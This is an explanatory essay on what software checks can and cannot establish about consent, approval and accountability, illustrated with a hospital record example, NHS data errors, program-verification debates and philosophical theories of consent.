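# Software Checks, Human Consent and Accountability for Automated Decisions

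## What it means for an action to be checked, approved and consented to

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or carry out decisions that affect people. A hospital may use it to release records, a bank to refuse a loan, or a tax office to issue a tax demand. The software usually works as an automated pipeline, a chain of steps in which programs carry out most of the steps and staff sometimes intervene. The pipeline runs software checks, each of which compares an input or a proposed action with a specification (a written statement of conditions) and returns "pass" or "fail".

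People infer more from a passed check than a match with a specification. An employee who sees that every check has passed may conclude that the action is allowed, that the person affected has agreed to it, or at least that nobody can blame the employee if it turns out badly. These are ethical and legal conclusions, which a match with a specification does not obviously support. How far it supports them depends on what consent and approval are, and on what kind of rightness is in dispute.

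### A hospital record

In this invented example, a hospital's software is about to send a patient's record to a research database. The record includes her name, and the research project's rules require consent from every patient whose record is added. The software checks the file against the format the database accepts, and the file passes. The program that will send it has access permission, a technical setting that lets a user or a program perform an operation. A field in the record, the consent flag, reads "true" because a script copied the value from a form the patient signed for another study. A supervisor sees a summary and clicks "approve" after four seconds. Nobody has asked the patient about this database, and she has never agreed to it.

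| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The file format passes | The file has the structure that the database accepts | Whether the contents are accurate, and whether anyone may send them |
| The program has access permission | The system's settings let this program read and send records | Whether anyone with authority over the records allowed this use |
| The consent flag reads "true" | The field holds the value that the specification demands | Whether the patient agreed to anything, and if so to what |
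| The supervisor clicks "approve" | Someone with that role let the transfer go ahead | Whether he looked into the facts, and whether the patient agreed |

Everything in the middle column is true, and no component has broken down. The problem is mostly the flag. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* analyses consent as one person's consent to another's doing something to her under a certain description. The patient agreed to the use of her record under the description "the earlier study". A field that can hold only "true" or "false" cannot record that description, so the value lost its meaning when the script copied it. If she had signed a broader form, the copied value might have been correct. Since 2018, for instance, United States federal regulations have allowed people who give blood in a trial to authorise its use in any future trial.

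The example also depends on the rule that this project needs consent, since not all research does. Review boards in the United States may waive consent for some studies that pose no more than minimal risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument that individual consent may protect patients poorly in observational studies of anonymised health records, because the main danger is a breach of data security, which few patients can assess. In the example, the patient's lack of consent is a serious objection to the transfer because her name is on the file and a consent rule is in force. It would not by itself make the transfer wrong if the file were anonymous and an exemption from consent applied.

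Something similar to the copied flag happened in Britain in 1999, when the body that ran the national organ donor register moved to a new computer system and used faulty conversion software to load wishes that people had recorded on their driving licence applications. Lansley (2010), in *Independent Review of the NHS Organ Donor Register*, told Parliament that the people concerned had chosen to donate some of their organs but not all. The form let applicants offer everything or tick particular organs, and about 13 per cent of those who joined the register this way ticked particular ones. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Various scripts and briefing papers used in handling the error* put the number of records possibly affected at about 800,000, just under five per cent of the register. Nobody discovered the error for about eleven years. By then, relatives in 25 cases had agreed to the donation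 of a particular organ based on inaccurate information about what the dead person wanted.

Sir Gordon Duff, who led the independent review, concluded that systematic data verification in 1999 would have avoided the error. His finding supports the use of checks. A program that compared each new record with the original application would have tested whether the record was accurate, but one that only confirmed that each field held a permitted value would have passed the faulty records.

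### The patient's consent and the supervisor's approval

In everyday English, a patient "consents" to the use of her record and a supervisor "consents" to a transfer, but these are different acts. Consent, as used here, is a person's permission for something that would otherwise infringe their right. Approval is a decision by someone responsible for a process to let an action go ahead.

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, describe a patient's consent as authorisation. The patient uses whatever right, power or control she has in the situation to give someone else the right to act, and in doing so takes on some responsibility for what follows. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish this from assent, since a patient who goes along with a doctor's order may have submitted to it, as a child submits to a school principal's spanking, without giving permission.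 They hold that informed consent requires the patient to substantially understand what she is doing, be substantially free of control by others, and intentionally authorise the professional to proceed. Philosophers disagree about how consent changes what others may do, but most of their theories start from an act of the person who holds the right.

The supervisor decides on matters that are not his own, using authority the hospital gave him. The hospital also decides what he should examine and can overrule him. He must give reasons for his decisions, and he misuses his authority if he blocks a transfer because he dislikes the patient or lets one through because his shift is ending. The patient does not have to give reasons for hers. When a substantial intervention in her body or private sphere requires her consent, it is impermissible without that consent, even if her physicians recommend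 it and other people would benefit, unless it would avert a severe danger to others. She may also change her mind after agreeing several times.

The supervisor can therefore verify the patient's consent but cannot give it for her. Her consent also does not oblige him to approve the transfer. If he learns that the database is insecure, he should stop the transfer even if she consents.

The line is less sharp where one person decides for another. A patient who cannot make decisions may have a proxy, whose agreement then takes the place of hers. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could, in an uncommon case, autonomously authorise a physician to make all her treatment decisions. In both situations, the decision-maker is linked to the patient by a rule made for people in her condition or by her own act, whereas the supervisor's job title creates no such link.

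Errors in the organ donor register undermined both the donors' permission and their families' endorsement. NHS Blood and Transplant stressed in its briefings that every affected donor had wanted to donate organs, and that no organs were removed without written endorsement from the family or next of kin. A fair account should include both points, since nobody had become a donor against their will. Yet the script for telephone calls to the families has one blank for the organ that the relative donated and another for the organ that the relative had wished to donate. The donor had given permission for something other than what was taken, and the family's endorsement could not correct the mistake, because the staff who spoke to the family had relied on the same faulty record. The hospital supervisor is in a similar position. Leaving aside how much a hurried approval is worth, if his screen displays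 only the word "true", he would learn no more by looking at it for four minutes than for four seconds.

Institutions have given "consent" another meaning. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish a patient's autonomous authorisation from effective consent, which is whatever satisfies the rules of a hospital, a regulator or a court. These rules mainly govern the conduct of the professional seeking consent (what to disclose, how long to wait, who must witness the signature), because an institution can monitor conduct more easily than understanding. Some health professionals say "consenting the patient" when they mean getting a signature. The invented patient has given consent in neither sense, since she did not authorise the transfer and a form for another study does not satisfy this project's rules. The only condition met is the software specification's requirement that the field hold a certain value.

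### Morally permissible, lawful and legally valid

Calling an action "right" can mean any of several things. An action is morally permissible if no moral duty forbids it, and lawful if no law forbids it. It is legally valid if it has the legal effect it purports to have, as when a sale transfers ownership or a will disposes of an estate.

A will can be lawful to make and still have no effect. Under the *Wills Act 1837, Section 9*, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a will is valid only if the person making it signs it or acknowledges the signature in front of at least two witnesses present at the same time. If a man writes out his wishes and signs them in front of only one neighbour, he has broken no law and wronged nobody, but the document does not leave his house to anyone.

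In sales law, by contrast, an act can breach a duty and still take effect. Under *Part III Effects of the Contract* of the United Kingdom's Sale of Goods Act 1979, a buyer ordinarily gets no better title than the seller had if the seller was not the owner and lacked the owner's authority or consent, but the Act makes exceptions. Suppose a dealer sells a piano to Anna, who becomes its owner and leaves it in the shop until she can collect it. The dealer then sells it again and delivers it to Ben, who acts in good faith and does not know about the first sale. The dealer has broken his obligations to Anna, and she did not authorise the second sale. But to protect a buyer who had no means of knowing this, section 24 gives the delivery the same effect as if the owner had expressly authorised it. The piano is therefore Ben's, and Anna must pursue the dealer.

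Moral and legal standards for consent can also differ. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, aged nineteen, who gives a kidney to her badly injured twin after detailed discussions with the transplant team, in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. Her parents, who were away at the time, sue the team for operating without authorisation. Carol understood the operation and freely chose it, which gives the surgeons a strong moral case, but her consent was not legally valid. The same chapter describes a North Carolina statute with the opposite problem. A signed form could count as valid consent even if the patient had heard nothing about the treatment, provided that a reasonable person would have consented if informed. A doctor who kept silent and relied on that rule might have acted legally while treating the patient with little respect.

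In the hospital case, the moral objection is that the transfer overrides a choice that belongs to the patient. Whether the transfer is lawful depends on local data protection and research law. Validity is hardly an issue for sending the file, which is a physical event that either happens or doesn't. It becomes an issue if the hospital also purports to grant the database a licence to use the record, because that grant may be void even though the data have arrived.

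### Three questions about a pass

Passing a check might justify an action in three senses. It might make the action right, show that the action is right, or excuse the person who relied on the check.

A pass makes an action right only if it is part of the reason the action is right, so that the same action without the pass would lack something. Law sometimes treats formal conditions this way. When a will requires two witnesses, their presence is a condition of its validity as well as evidence of it. A legislature or the two parties to a contract could in principle make a program's result a condition in the same way. Morality has no legislature to do this, but a patient might say that the hospital may send her record to any project whose request passes certain checks. A pass would then settle whether a particular transfer is permissible because she had said so, which the patient in the example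 did not.

A pass can show that an action is right simply by being good evidence of a fact that does not depend on the pass. How good the evidence is depends on how often the check passes cases it should fail and fails cases it should pass. Faden and Beauchamp apply this test to consent procedures. Other things being equal, they prefer rules that produce more real authorisations, let through fewer cases in which the patient did not autonomously authorise anything, and turn away fewer in which she did. They deny that rules become acceptable at any particular success rate, whether 60 per cent or 100. The copied flag does badly on this test. It is almost no evidence that the patient agreed, because it would read "true" whether she welcomed the new database, objected to it or had never heard of it.

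An excuse reduces or removes a person's blame for an action but leaves the action wrong. Digital Health's *Minister says opt-out data requests for 150,000 patients missed* (2018) reports a coding error in SystmOne, a records system that general practices in England used. Between March 2015 and June 2018, the error kept the objections of 150,000 patients from reaching NHS Digital, the national body that collected health data. The patients had asked it not to share their confidential information for purposes beyond their own care. An analyst at NHS Digital who looked for an objection from one of them would have found none, and it is hard to see what such an analyst did wrong, but the patients had still objected. The government's written statement, which Parallel Parliament (2018) reproduces, promised a letter to each patient and said that the error had never put patient care at risk. Even if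 that is correct, it does not answer a complaint about whose wishes should have decided how the information was used.

The same passed check can excuse one party and leave another to blame. American hospitals exchange records for patient care through a framework called Carequality, in which the party requesting a record states its purpose. Healthcare Innovation's *In Stipulated Judgment, GuardDog Telehealth Admits Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026) reports that in March 2026 GuardDog Telehealth admitted it had obtained records "by asserting a treatment purpose" and passed them to law firms. The admission was part of an agreed judgment with Epic, a health-record software maker that had sued together with several healthcare providers. A hospital that released a record because of the stated purpose has at least a partial excuse, but GuardDog has none, because it knew what it was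 doing with the records. Whether the parties in between are to blame is disputed. The plaintiffs allege that Health Gorilla, a network that connects companies to such exchanges, let other firms improperly obtain nearly 300,000 records. Health Gorilla has asked the court to dismiss the case, and TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* reports the company's argument that the lawsuit itself threatens the exchange of records.

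The supervisor's excuse depends on what he would have found by looking carefully. If one more click would have opened the old form, with the name of the other study at the top, he has little excuse. If the system gave him no way to open it, the blame shifts towards whoever copied the flag and whoever designed the approval screen without giving him the means to judge.

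## What a software check establishes

How much the supervisor may infer from a pass depends on what the program compared with what. Formally, a software check is a function C of an input x and a specification S:

C(x, S) = pass if x satisfies S, and fail if it does not.

The input may be a file, a proposed action or another program. Only x and S affect the result.

### Six kinds of check

A hospital might send patients' records to researchers after a program has removed the names. A date of birth in those records passes a format check if it is a real calendar date, even if it is another patient's.

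The research institute signs its request with a private key, a secret number that only the institute should hold. The hospital's software checks this digital signature with the matching public key. In practice, a pass means that someone used the private key to sign exactly this message and that the message hasn't changed since. It doesn't establish that the institute signed the message, because a thief who had copied the key could produce an equally valid signature. It also doesn't establish that the message is true, because even an honest signatory can sign a false statement.

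The sending program also needs permission to access the files. Passing this check means only that the operating system found a setting that lets the program read them.

A policy rule is a condition on stored values, such as "release the record if the study is on the approved list and the consent flag is 'true'". A pass means that the stored values met the condition when the program read them.

In a formal proof of a program, the input x is itself a program. The specification has an entry condition, which must be true when the program starts, and an exit condition, which must be true when it ends. A pass means that whenever the entry condition holds, the program will finish and the exit condition will hold. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a proof covers every case that meets the entry condition. The hospital might have a proof that, for every record in the standard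 layout, its program returns the same record with an empty name field. That proof would still hold if the program left the patient's name in the doctor's notes further down the record, as in "Mrs Okafor slept badly".

The hospital adds a learned classifier to catch such notes. This is a program whose criteria come from examples instead of a written rule. Its developers collected thousands of notes that people had marked as containing a name or not, and used them to adjust the program until its scores mostly agreed with the marks. A record passes if its score is below a threshold, say 0.5. The pass establishes only that the score was below the threshold. Anyone who concludes that the record contains no name is inferring it from the score, with an error rate measured on other records. A note with an unusual name can score 0.2 and pass without any malfunction.

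### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes whether a system conforms to its specification, from validation, which establishes whether the system is right for its purpose. In everyday usage, "validation" often means what engineers call verification. A web form "validates" an email address by confirming that it contains an @ sign and a domain name, and "record validated" usually means that a file matched a format. An employee who takes "validated" to mean "suitable for this study" has probably misunderstood what the software's developers meant.

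Richard Hill, who had spent ten years on statistical software, distinguished two kinds of error in a letter in Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Bugs are departures from the program's specification, and he argued that adequate testing finds the serious ones. Other errors are in the specification itself. Neither a proof nor a test against the specification can detect these, because the program meets the specification. Users find them quickly, and they are often very expensive to fix. Hill cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48 per cent of their staff hours on maintaining and enhancing software. Only 17 per cent of that time went on emergency fixes and routine debugging, while 40 per cent went on enhancements for users. The figures are consistent with his view but don't prove it, since users also ask for changes when their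 needs change.

### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Officers at a threat-assessment conference doubted the warning because the system was new, tensions were fairly low and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) recounts the incident from press reports of the time.

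Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, used the incident to ask what a proof of the warning program, had one existed, would have been worth. His answer starts from the fact that programmers first adopt a model of the world, which keeps some features and drops the rest, and then write their programs in terms of that model. A program that calculates drug doses, for example, may treat absorption as proportional to the patient's weight. In the model behind some traffic lights, vehicles contain enough metal to trigger a detector under the road, so cyclists can have trouble getting a green light.

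The specification and the program are both written in the terms of this model. The specification describes what should happen, the program describes how, and a proof of correctness shows that the two descriptions are consistent. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". The proof does not cover the relation between the model and the world, and Smith said that no theory of that relation existed. If the designers at Thule had no moon in their model, it would have been missing from both the specification and the program, and the two could still have been perfectly consistent. A simulation would also have lacked the moon, because its designers would have built the simulated sky from the same model.

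Smith still saw value in attempting proofs, because the attempt forces people to spell out their model and exposes many simple errors. He thought people have the same problem, since they also reason from partial models. The officers had an advantage over the warning system because they knew something about Khrushchev's travels, which no radar model included.

### The quarrel over program proofs

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) criticised program proofs by comparing them with proofs in mathematics. Mathematicians, they observed, rarely write out a complete formal deduction. They come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it, use the result and connect it with other results. Even then they make mistakes, and one proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. They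 argued that program proofs get no such scrutiny because they are too long and dull to read. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back 20,000 lines of proof with the message "VERIFIED". He knows that the program is formally correct, but not how dependable it is or what happens when it exceeds its limits. They added that requirements begin as informal wishes, so the step to a formal specification must itself be informal.

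The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied that a general election does not settle whether a theorem is correct, and that a program without a demonstration of its correctness is like a conjecture. Another defender of verification, in a letter in the same issue of Communications of the ACM, pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either. Programmers trust the compiler, and might come to trust a proof checker. The entry condition specifies a program's limits, and the program can test whether its input lies within them.

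These replies have held up fairly well. De Millo and his co-authors predicted that the message "VERIFIED" would never appear for a real-life program, but by 2009 researchers had a machine-checked proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. That proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. The 1979 paper's argument about the informal step has held up better than its prediction. The longer letter accepted that argument, saying that a full proof of correctness has a formal part and an informal part, and that neither is valid without the other. Lamport, in a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* in Communications of the ACM, credited the 1979 paper with excellent observations and some wrong conclusions.

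The philosopher James Fetzer made a more sweeping claim in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm by deduction alone because it is abstract, but that a program running on a computer is a physical cause, and knowledge of physical causes comes from experience and is never certain. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". Smith's paper describes a fitting case from another American warning system, in which a faulty chip put random digits into the number of missiles sighted.

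In *Editorial Process Verification* (Communications of the ACM, 1989), ten computer scientists protested that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, because researchers in the field did not promise absolute guarantees and had carefully stated the limits of their proofs. Fetzer answered that his target was Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, who had described programming as an exact science in which all the consequences of running a program could in principle be deduced from its text. He also denied having called verification useless, and said he objected only to pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee performance. The two sides therefore disagreed less than the tone of their letters suggests.

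In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise treats program proofs as ordinary applied mathematics. Engineers prove theorems about a model of a bridge or a computer, and those theorems apply to the real thing to the extent that the model fits it. Models of computers fit unusually well because people designed the machines and understand how they work. But someone who relies on a computer system also needs a good model of its surroundings and its users, including their beliefs, wishes and physical abilities. Barwise thought this was much harder than modelling the solar system.

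Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a shorter refutation of the literal claim that verification is impossible. Verifying a real program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that the program meets it. This does little to answer Fetzer's worry about performance, because a specification that every program meets rules out no behaviour. The example also shows that someone who sees a pass but not the specification can't tell whether the check ruled anything out.

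Nancy Leveson, who signed the protest against Fetzer, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification shows only that two formal models are consistent. She also wrote that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. The proportion may differ for decisions about loans or records.

### How a correct pass can accompany a wrong action

A pass is correct if the check worked as designed and the input satisfies the specification. The action that follows can still be wrong in four ways.

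A specification may not capture what the programmer wanted. Smith gives the example of a program that should split a number C into factors, with the specification "produce A and B such that A × B = C". Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification, but the programmer wanted 2 and 7. If the programmer then rules out 1, the program may return −1 and −14. A bad specification can affect a whole population, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts from averaged income instead of what people had earned in each fortnight.

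A program's inputs may be false. Smith describes an operator who loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack onto a computer in the American warning system. When the main computer developed a problem, the one with the tape automatically took over, and staff briefly mistook the simulation for a real attack. The program could have processed the tape without error. The copied consent flag is a less dramatic example of a false input, and a better rule for reading it would not have helped.

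A specification may also omit a condition that nobody thought to write down. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, use at most 200 watts, cost less than $100 to make and hold half a cubic metre. The contract does not forbid the refrigerator from flinging projectiles when someone opens the door. A human supplier would take this for granted, but a program has only the written conditions. The longer letter of 1979 concedes that verified programs will have such faults, like sending a cheque for $0.00 because nobody told the program not to, and compares them to workers who slow a business down by obeying every rule. These omissions are not sharply distinct from bad specifications, since the factoring rule also left something out. But its author knew what he wanted and could repair the rule after seeing one wrong answer, whereas nobody could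 list every condition for the refrigerator and nobody at Thule had thought of the moon.

The fourth way involves several actions that each pass the check but together form something prohibited. United States law requires banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and section 5324 of title 31 of the United States Code makes it a crime to split up a transaction to evade the report. Suppose a man with $27,000 in cash deposits $9,000 on each of three days so that the bank will not report him. A program that compares each deposit with the threshold correctly finds each one too small to require a report. The man has still committed a crime, even if he earned the money honestly.

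A check on the running total would flag him. It would also flag a restaurant owner who deposits $9,000 of takings every evening and has never thought about the threshold. The two differ in their purpose, which deposit slips do not record. Program proofs raise a related problem. De Millo and his co-authors saw no reason to believe that many small verifications add up to a big one. The letter's author replied that a program with n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, one for each subroutine and one for the main program that calls them. A bank that checks only single deposits has no equivalent of the proof for the main program.

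### Ten thousand records and one classifier

A classifier adds ordinary statistical error to these problems. Suppose the hospital wants to send out 10,000 records, one per patient, and 100 of them still contain the patient's name, which its rules forbid. The classifier catches 95 per cent of those violations but wrongly stops 5 per cent of the 9,900 records that comply with the rules.

| | Passed | Stopped | Total |
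|---|---|---|---|
| Record without a name | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Record with a name | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 9,410 | 590 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,410 records that pass, 5 are violations, or 1 in 1,882, compared with 1 in 100 before the check. A pass is therefore strong evidence that a record contains no name, but how far to trust it depends on how common violations were to begin with. If 2,000 of the 10,000 records had contained names, the same classifier would have passed 7,700 records, 100 of them violations, which is 1 in 77. The hospital therefore cannot work out how far to trust a pass just from a supplier's statement that the product "catches 95 per cent of violations". Only 95 of the 590 stopped records contain a name, so being stopped does not show that a record contains one.

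Suppose Mrs Okafor's record is one of the five. The figures show that the hospital used a fairly effective filter and could have expected about five failures in a batch like this one. Both facts are relevant to whether the hospital was careless, but they do not make the release of her record permissible. The 1 in 1,882 chance was a reasonable estimate for someone who knew only that the record had passed. Anyone who has read the notes knows that her name is there and that sending the record broke the rule.

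The figures also don't show why the classifier missed her name. The five failures may be random, or they may have a common cause. Suppose ten of the 100 names were Nigerian, and the classifier missed five of those and none of the other 90. The table would be the same, but a patient with a Nigerian name in her notes would have had a one in two chance of exposure. To find out whether this happened, Mrs Okafor would need the miss rate for names like hers, which the hospital can calculate only if it has tested the classifier on enough of them.

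## How consent changes what others may do

If Mrs Okafor had told the hospital that she didn't mind researchers seeing her name, her file would have been the same and the classifier would have given it the same score. The hospital would still have broken its own rule by sending the record, but it would not have wronged her. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, gives the more familiar example of borrowing and stealing. A borrower and a thief may wheel away the same bicycle in the same way, but only the borrower has the owner's consent.

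### Claims, duties, liberties and powers

Lawyers often describe such changes in terms from Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal scholar of the early twentieth century. If Priya owns a bicycle, she has a claim against her neighbour Tom that he leave it alone, and Tom has a corresponding duty to her. The claim and the duty are the same relation, described from each person's position. Tom has a liberty (Hohfeld called it a "privilege") to ride the bicycle if he has no duty to Priya not to ride it. A power is the ability to change such relations by choice. When Priya tells Tom "Take it for the afternoon", she uses her power to suspend his duty until the evening.

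Priya's words give Tom only a liberty. Unless she also promises to help, he has no claim on her to look for the key to the lock. Everyone else in the street still has a duty to leave the bicycle alone. Having a power is different from being free to use it. If Priya has promised her sister never to lend the bicycle, she breaks that promise by lending it to Tom, but Tom still has her permission.

Before a patient agrees to an operation on her knee, the surgeon has a duty not to cut her. Her consent removes that duty for this operation, even though the incision would be the same without it.

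### Raz on normative powers

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz generalised from legal powers in 1972 to what he called normative powers, which include the power to change moral duties. Promising, permitting and commanding are standard examples. According to Lewinsohn (2024), in *The ‘natural unintelligibility’ of normative powers*, Raz required that the act produce its consequences "normatively and not causally". *Legal Powers in Private Law* illustrates the difference with a man who charms his neighbour into inviting the man's friend to dinner. The man helped to bring about the friend's permission to enter the neighbour's house, but only the neighbour had the power to give it. Pruss (2022), in *Normative powers*, suggests that a promise partly constitutes the resulting obligation instead of causing it, much as putting a ball in the net partly constitutes scoring a goal.

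People also change their duties without using a power. Lewinsohn quotes examples from the philosopher H. A. Prichard: someone who hurts another person's feelings acquires a duty to soothe them, and a new father acquires a duty to feed and educate his child. Neither person acquires the duty by declaring it. By contrast, Stone (2020), in *Normative Uncertainty, Normative Powers, and Limits on Freedom of Contract*, says that the point of consenting is to alter rights and duties. A person with the power of consent can intentionally determine whether someone else's action wrongs her.

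A software check can change what people ought to do in a more ordinary way. Laitinen observes in *Normative Powers, Agency, and Time* that a full bin is a reason to empty it. Similarly, a failed check on an infusion pump is a reason for a nurse to stop the pump. This reason comes from what the failure indicates about the pump, and nobody has exercised a power over the nurse or the patient.

Some philosophers doubt that people have natural normative powers, meaning powers that do not depend on social conventions. Murphy argues against them in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We’ll Grant you All* (2025), and Lewinsohn argues that rational, well-informed people could not make a promise without relying on conventions. Laitinen defends natural powers with a story about two tired strangers in a desert. One offers to fetch water for both, the other accepts and waits, and the first comes back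 without any for him. No institution governs them, yet the promise seems to have given the first stranger an extra reason to bring the water. A sceptic could answer that both men learned the convention of promising before they entered the desert.

### A state of mind, a communication or both

Philosophers also disagree about what a person must do to consent. One theory treats consent as a mental state. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called it "an act of will". Suppose Priya decides to lend Tom the bicycle and texts him to say so, but the message never arrives. Tom takes the bicycle anyway, unaware of her decision. Priya may think him rude, but she had already chosen to allow what he did, and it is hard to say what choice of hers he overrode.

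The theory that consent is a mental state is harder to accept in surgery. Suppose a patient privately decides to have an operation, and a surgeon who doesn't know this sedates her and operates before she says anything. On this theory, he has not infringed her right. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander has a partial answer, which Singh summarises. A person does wrong by acting without the other's mental consent where it is necessary, and is culpable if he acts without believing that he has it. The surgeon is therefore culpable even though his patient had consented in her own mind, but many people would say that he also wronged her.

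Others, including Tom Dougherty, hold that consent requires some outward expression, which can be slight. A patient who sees a nurse approaching with a syringe and does not protest has consented, because people conventionally understand her silence that way. This theory explains why a borrower seems to have done nothing wrong if a car owner says "Yes, take it" while privately refusing, so that he can report the borrower to the police. The theory is unconvincing when the consent is a slip of the tongue. If a patient means her left knee but says "right", a surgeon who then opens the healthy knee has done what she said, but few people would say that she agreed to it.

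A hybrid theory requires both the mental state and the expression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that medical consent may support some version of it, because a patient must normally express her consent and must also have some understanding of what she is agreeing to. It cites Alexander in this connection too, so the boundaries between the theories are loose. The simple versions give these verdicts:

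| Case | Mental state | Communication | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient decides to have the operation but tells nobody | Consent | No consent | No consent |
| The patient means the left knee but says "right" | No consent for the right knee | Consent for the right knee | No consent for the right knee |
| The owner says "take it" but privately refuses | No consent | Consent | No consent |

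Someone who thinks both surgeons lacked consent and the borrower had it cannot accept any of the three columns. Defenders of the communication theory could amend it to discount honest slips while still holding deceivers to their words, but they would then have to explain why one kind of hidden thought matters and the other doesn't.

### Whether a machine could consent

If consent is a mental state, a program can consent only if it has a will or something sufficiently like one, and a message such as "request accepted" does not establish that it does. On a common version of the communication theory, consenting requires communicating an intention, which a program without intentions cannot do. On a looser version, the public meaning of the message is enough, so a program could consent by sending one.

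Singh's own proposal for software agents combines these ideas. Singh treats granting consent as a social action that empowers the recipient, and expects an agent to consent before it takes on a role in a system. Singh also requires the consenter to have a matching intention and give the matter full attention, which again raises the question of whether a program can have such mental states.

These theories concern the act of consenting, which has an effect only if whoever consents holds the relevant power. A program with a mind and a sincere intention might waive its own rights, if it had any, but it would have no more power over Mrs Okafor's record than the man in the dinner example has over his neighbour's front door. She could perhaps authorise software to agree for her, but its power would then come from her.

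### Conditions for valid consent

A patient's sincere agreement is valid consent only if she is competent, adequately informed and free from coercion. Her consent covers only what she agreed to and lasts only until she withdraws it.

*The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* defines competence as the ability to perform a task. A patient may be competent to consent to a simple, low-risk procedure but not to a complicated and dangerous one, and someone who is incompetent during a manic episode may be competent afterwards. Competence comes in degrees, but a hospital has to decide whether to ask the patient or somebody else for consent, so it needs a threshold. A program can compare a test score with that threshold, but choosing it requires a value judgement about which mistakes are worse.

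The information condition is more controversial. Courts have variously required doctors to disclose what professionals usually mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what the particular patient would find relevant given her own values. Disclosure does not guarantee understanding, and many people in placebo-controlled trials do not realize that they might not get the treatment under study. Some patients also understand the risks without being told, such as a surgeon who needs an operation and may already know them all.

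Faden and Beauchamp require substantial understanding for informed consent. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges the view that consent is valid when it represents an autonomous authorisation. On a fair transaction view, a research participant's consent can be valid if the researchers treated her fairly and gave her a real opportunity to understand, even if she didn't take it.

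Consent is not voluntary if it results from coercion or manipulation. If a woman agrees to give a kidney because her family threatened her, the surgeon should not rely on her consent, even though she signed the form and he did not threaten her. Poverty is a harder case. Stone concludes that an agreement someone accepted only because of an unjust distribution of wealth can still be valid, provided that it reasonably resolves the parties' uncertainty about how they ought to respond to the injustice.

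*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) illustrates the problem of scope with a voice actor who lets a company use her recordings for audiobook narration. A speech model trained on them could imitate her endorsing a politician, which she never agreed to. European data protection law allows people to withdraw consent to data processing at any time, but developers may find it very hard to remove the influence of one person's recordings from a trained model. Her consent still ends when she withdraws it, so the developer may be unable to honour its commitment to her.

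### What software can check about consent

Some of the institutional rules that make consent effective, in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, are easy for software to check. If a hospital requires a witness and a one-day wait between the request and the procedure, a program can look for the witness's signature and compare two dates. If the rules require nothing else and the entries are accurate, passing both checks shows that the consent is effective. Other rules are harder to program. The North Carolina statute, for example, depends on what a reasonable person would have understood, which isn't recorded in any field on a form.

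A check like this cannot determine from the record whether a patient has autonomously authorised an operation. Suppose two patients sign the same form after the same explanation and the same one-day wait. The first understands the operation and wants it, while the second believes that her doctor will stop treating her if she refuses. Only the first has autonomously authorised the operation, but their records are identical in every entry that the check uses. Since the result depends only on the input and the specification, every such check must give both patients the same result.

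The hospital could add questions about the risks and about pressure from other people. The answers would distinguish some of these pairs, and a pass would be better evidence than before, possibly better than the impression of a nurse with ten other patients to see. But a patient who understands and one whose son told her which boxes to tick could still give the same correct answers.

If the fair-transaction model is right, software can check more of what matters. A recording can show whether a researcher explained the trial clearly, allowed time for questions and made no threats, though not, by itself, whether what the researcher said was true.

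Faden and Beauchamp don't expect an institution's rules to match autonomous authorisation exactly. An institution may also consider the welfare of patients and what it can fairly demand of staff. But they place the burden of proof on anyone who defends a departure from that standard.

### Why a pass alone waives nothing

The difference between reporting that conditions hold and using a power over someone's rights supports the following argument:

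1. An act that would infringe a right is permissible only if someone with the power to waive the right has done so, or if the act has another justification.
2. The power to waive a right belongs to the person who holds it or to someone she has authorised.
3. A pass indicates that certain conditions hold. It does not exercise a power to waive a right unless someone entitled to do so has given it that effect.
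4. Therefore a pass alone waives nothing, and an act that would infringe a right still needs a waiver or another justification.

### Acts that need no waiver

Many permissible acts need no consent. A doctor may look across the desk at a mole on a patient's cheek without asking, but needs consent to examine the patient's testicles. Faden and Beauchamp would leave many routine, low-risk decisions about treatment to physicians. The first premise is consistent with this because it covers only acts that would infringe a right, but it doesn't identify those acts. A hospital and its patients could accept the whole argument and still disagree about whether sending anonymised records to researchers infringes anyone's right.

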